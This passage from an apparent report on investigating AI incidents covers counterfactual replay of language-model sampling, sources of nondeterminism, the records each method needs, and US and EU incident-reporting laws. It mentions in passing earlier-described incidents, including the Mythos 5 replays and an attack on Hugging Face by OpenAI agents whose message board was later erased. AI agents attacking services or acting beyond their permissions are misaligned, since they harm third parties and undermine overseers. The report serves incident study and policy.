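The alternative is to keep the random draws from the original run and change only the prompt. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, point out that reusing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, is not enough, because the draws may no longer line up if the two inputs differ in length. Their method instead saves the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes little memory.

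#### One draw, two answers

Even with the draws saved, somebody has to decide what the same draw means after the probabilities change. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four options:

| Option | Original probability | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
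| 4 | 20% | 50% |

A simple sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into sections, one for each option, with lengths equal to the options' probabilities. It then draws a random number and picks the option whose section contains it. Suppose it picked option 2. If the sections are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5, and after the change that range belongs to option 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same range belongs to option 4. In every experiment, both samplers pick any given option at the same rate, so measuring rates cannot show which answer is right.

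Option 3 is a strange answer, since the change made it less likely and left option 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such results with a different sampler, which picks the option with the highest value of

log(probability) + noise.

Each option has its own noise, drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. With noise of that shape, the sampler picks each option with exactly its assigned probability. To find the counterfactual, the investigator keeps the noise and changes the probabilities. The choice can then move only to an option that has become more likely relative to the original choice. In the example, option 2 could change only to option 4. If nobody had saved the noise, the probability of that change would be about 23%.

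With two outcomes, harm and no harm, this rule implies monotonicity. In the example of the warning, the probability of necessity is therefore the lower limit, 50%. Independent draws gave 70%, and other samplers with the same rates could give anything up to 100%. All of these values fit the same data, so the answer depends on what we assume about the draws. For a long run the rule guarantees even less, because it applies to each token and not to the harm at the end, and once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text.

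*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defends the Gumbel rule mainly on the grounds that researchers have long used a similar model of human choices. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may not suit every application. The rule can also lose its guarantee when the program considers only the most likely tokens, as many programs do.

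A developer could avoid some of this argument by building the Gumbel rule into its sampler, as Chatzi and colleagues did, and saving the generator's states. Replaying the run with an edited prompt would then show what that program would have produced if everything else had stayed the same. An ordinary sampler with saved draws would also give a definite answer, but that answer might depend on the order in which the program lists its vocabulary, which is a poor reason to blame or excuse an operator for leaving out a warning.

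In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object to matching tokens at all. In their example, an agent in a text game sees a bear and chooses option 2, which means hiding. An investigator asks what it would have done if it had seen a lion, but in that scene option 2 means facing the animal. Keeping the token-level noise makes option 2 more likely, even though the agent was cautious with the bear. Pona and colleagues sort actions by meaning, such as cautious or brave, and carry the category over to the new scene. Their method kept the meaning more consistent in a game and two writing tasks. However, the investigator has to choose the categories, and opposing experts could choose different ones.

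### When one rerun is enough

This problem doesn't arise for a deterministic system, which always gives the same output for the same input. Given the full input that led to the harmful output, p is 1. The rate without the supposed cause, q, is either 0 or 1, and both limits become 1 − q. A single rerun without the supposed cause shows whether q is 0 or 1. One recalculation would therefore have shown whether the supposed cause changed Rodríguez's COMPAS score, though it could not have shown how the parole board would have voted.

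A language model's output can vary between identical runs even when the temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, is set to zero. The program then always takes the most likely token, but small rounding differences can change which token that is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces such variation to limited numerical precision. In a test described in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers gave the model Qwen3-8B one prompt, both on its own and in four different batches, since servers usually process several requests together. In one batch, the output differed from the 58th token onwards. Before changing anything, an investigator should therefore replay the run several times and check that it reproduces the original output.

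### Rival views of an adequate explanation

Some researchers think outcome statistics are enough for many purposes. Dawid and Musio argue that decisions about the future need only the probabilities of outcomes under each option, and no counterfactuals. On this view, a regulator deciding whether to restrict a model can act on the rate of attacks without knowing why any of them happened. This position is sound for regulators, but it gives little help to someone like Eric Loomis, who wanted to know whether his own score was right.

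Supporters of controlled replay want to see the behaviour change when one thing changes. Replays gave the best evidence in the Mythos 5 case, and they can start from the circumstances of a particular incident. But an edit may change more than the researcher intended, and the result is still a rate. Different processes can also respond to the same edits in the same way. In the Mythos 5 replays, biased reasoning and a habit of following the plan in the notes could have done so.

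The main reason to study internal mechanisms is to separate those processes. If researchers could follow the computation from the notes to the command, they would not have to infer it from behaviour. The Tempe log shows how convincing such an account can be. The tools for language models are not yet good enough, and Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5's activations gave only weak evidence. Researchers also need to test an internal account by intervening on the network, because a pattern inside it may accompany a decision without affecting it.

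In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who reconstructed the age effect in COMPAS, argued for avoiding the problem by basing high-stakes decisions on models that people can read, not on opaque models with explanations added later. A simplified explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. She cites a short set of rules that is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

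Rudin's argument is strong for risk scores. With rules like those, Loomis could have worked out his own score and challenged the entry that raised it. Her proposal does not remove disputes about fairness, since a readable rule can still treat groups differently. Nobody has built a readable model that can do the work of an AI agent, but developers can put readable rules around an agent's model, such as a filter that blocks certain commands and records why.

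### The records each method needs

| Method | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Comparing rates | All runs, including harmless ones, and the reason each run had or lacked the supposed cause |
| Changing an input to a deterministic model | The exact model version, the full input and any cut-off score |
| Replaying a language model | The model version, the full context, the sampling settings and the generator's states |
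| Replaying an agent | The same records, plus the tools' replies and copies of the files, databases and web pages it used |
| Explaining an outcome from a log | Timed intermediate values and the code that used them |
| Tracing a model's origin | Dated copies of the weights from early in training |

The records for replaying an agent are the hardest to keep. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot keep a web page or database from changing, or control how a provider batches requests or which version of a model it uses. Saved replies from tools are useful only until the agent does something it didn't do in the original run.

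Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to first collect the most short-lived evidence they can access, such as the assembled context window. Those with access to the weights should also record a hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders can record only the version name that a service reports, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list checking which weights that name refers to as an open problem.

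### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to the state. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, objects that the laws do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. California does require developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years. But those documents describe the company's procedures, and someone investigating an incident would need the transcripts and the model.

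Illinois goes furthest of the three. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires yearly outside audits starting a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes reporting deadlines of 72 and 24 hours. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, not why a particular incident happened. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement but negotiators later removed it.

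The New York law also defines the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that these measures are a poor guide to an agent's risks, which depend more on its autonomy and tools. When people run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, its developer may never learn of an incident. Matias and Zhang add that nobody has set standards for analysing incidents, so reports from different companies may be hard to compare or trust.

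EU rules cover investigation in more detail. The AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems call for companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months and to investigate a serious incident after reporting it. A company must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. For the most capable general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice calls for developers to include a root cause analysis in their reports and to keep the relevant documentation for at least five years. The EU's product liability rules also give companies an incentive to disclose evidence, because they include a presumption against companies that withhold it.

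Under each of these EU rules, the company investigates itself. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation. California officials said the attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. An outside investigation did take place, but it was voluntary and OpenAI set its scope.

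Kara recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. He also wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve. The timing of that duty would matter as much as the list of data. OpenAI erased the agents' earlier message board on 6 July, a week before Hugging Face shut them out, so a duty that began only when someone reported an incident would have come too late to preserve the board.
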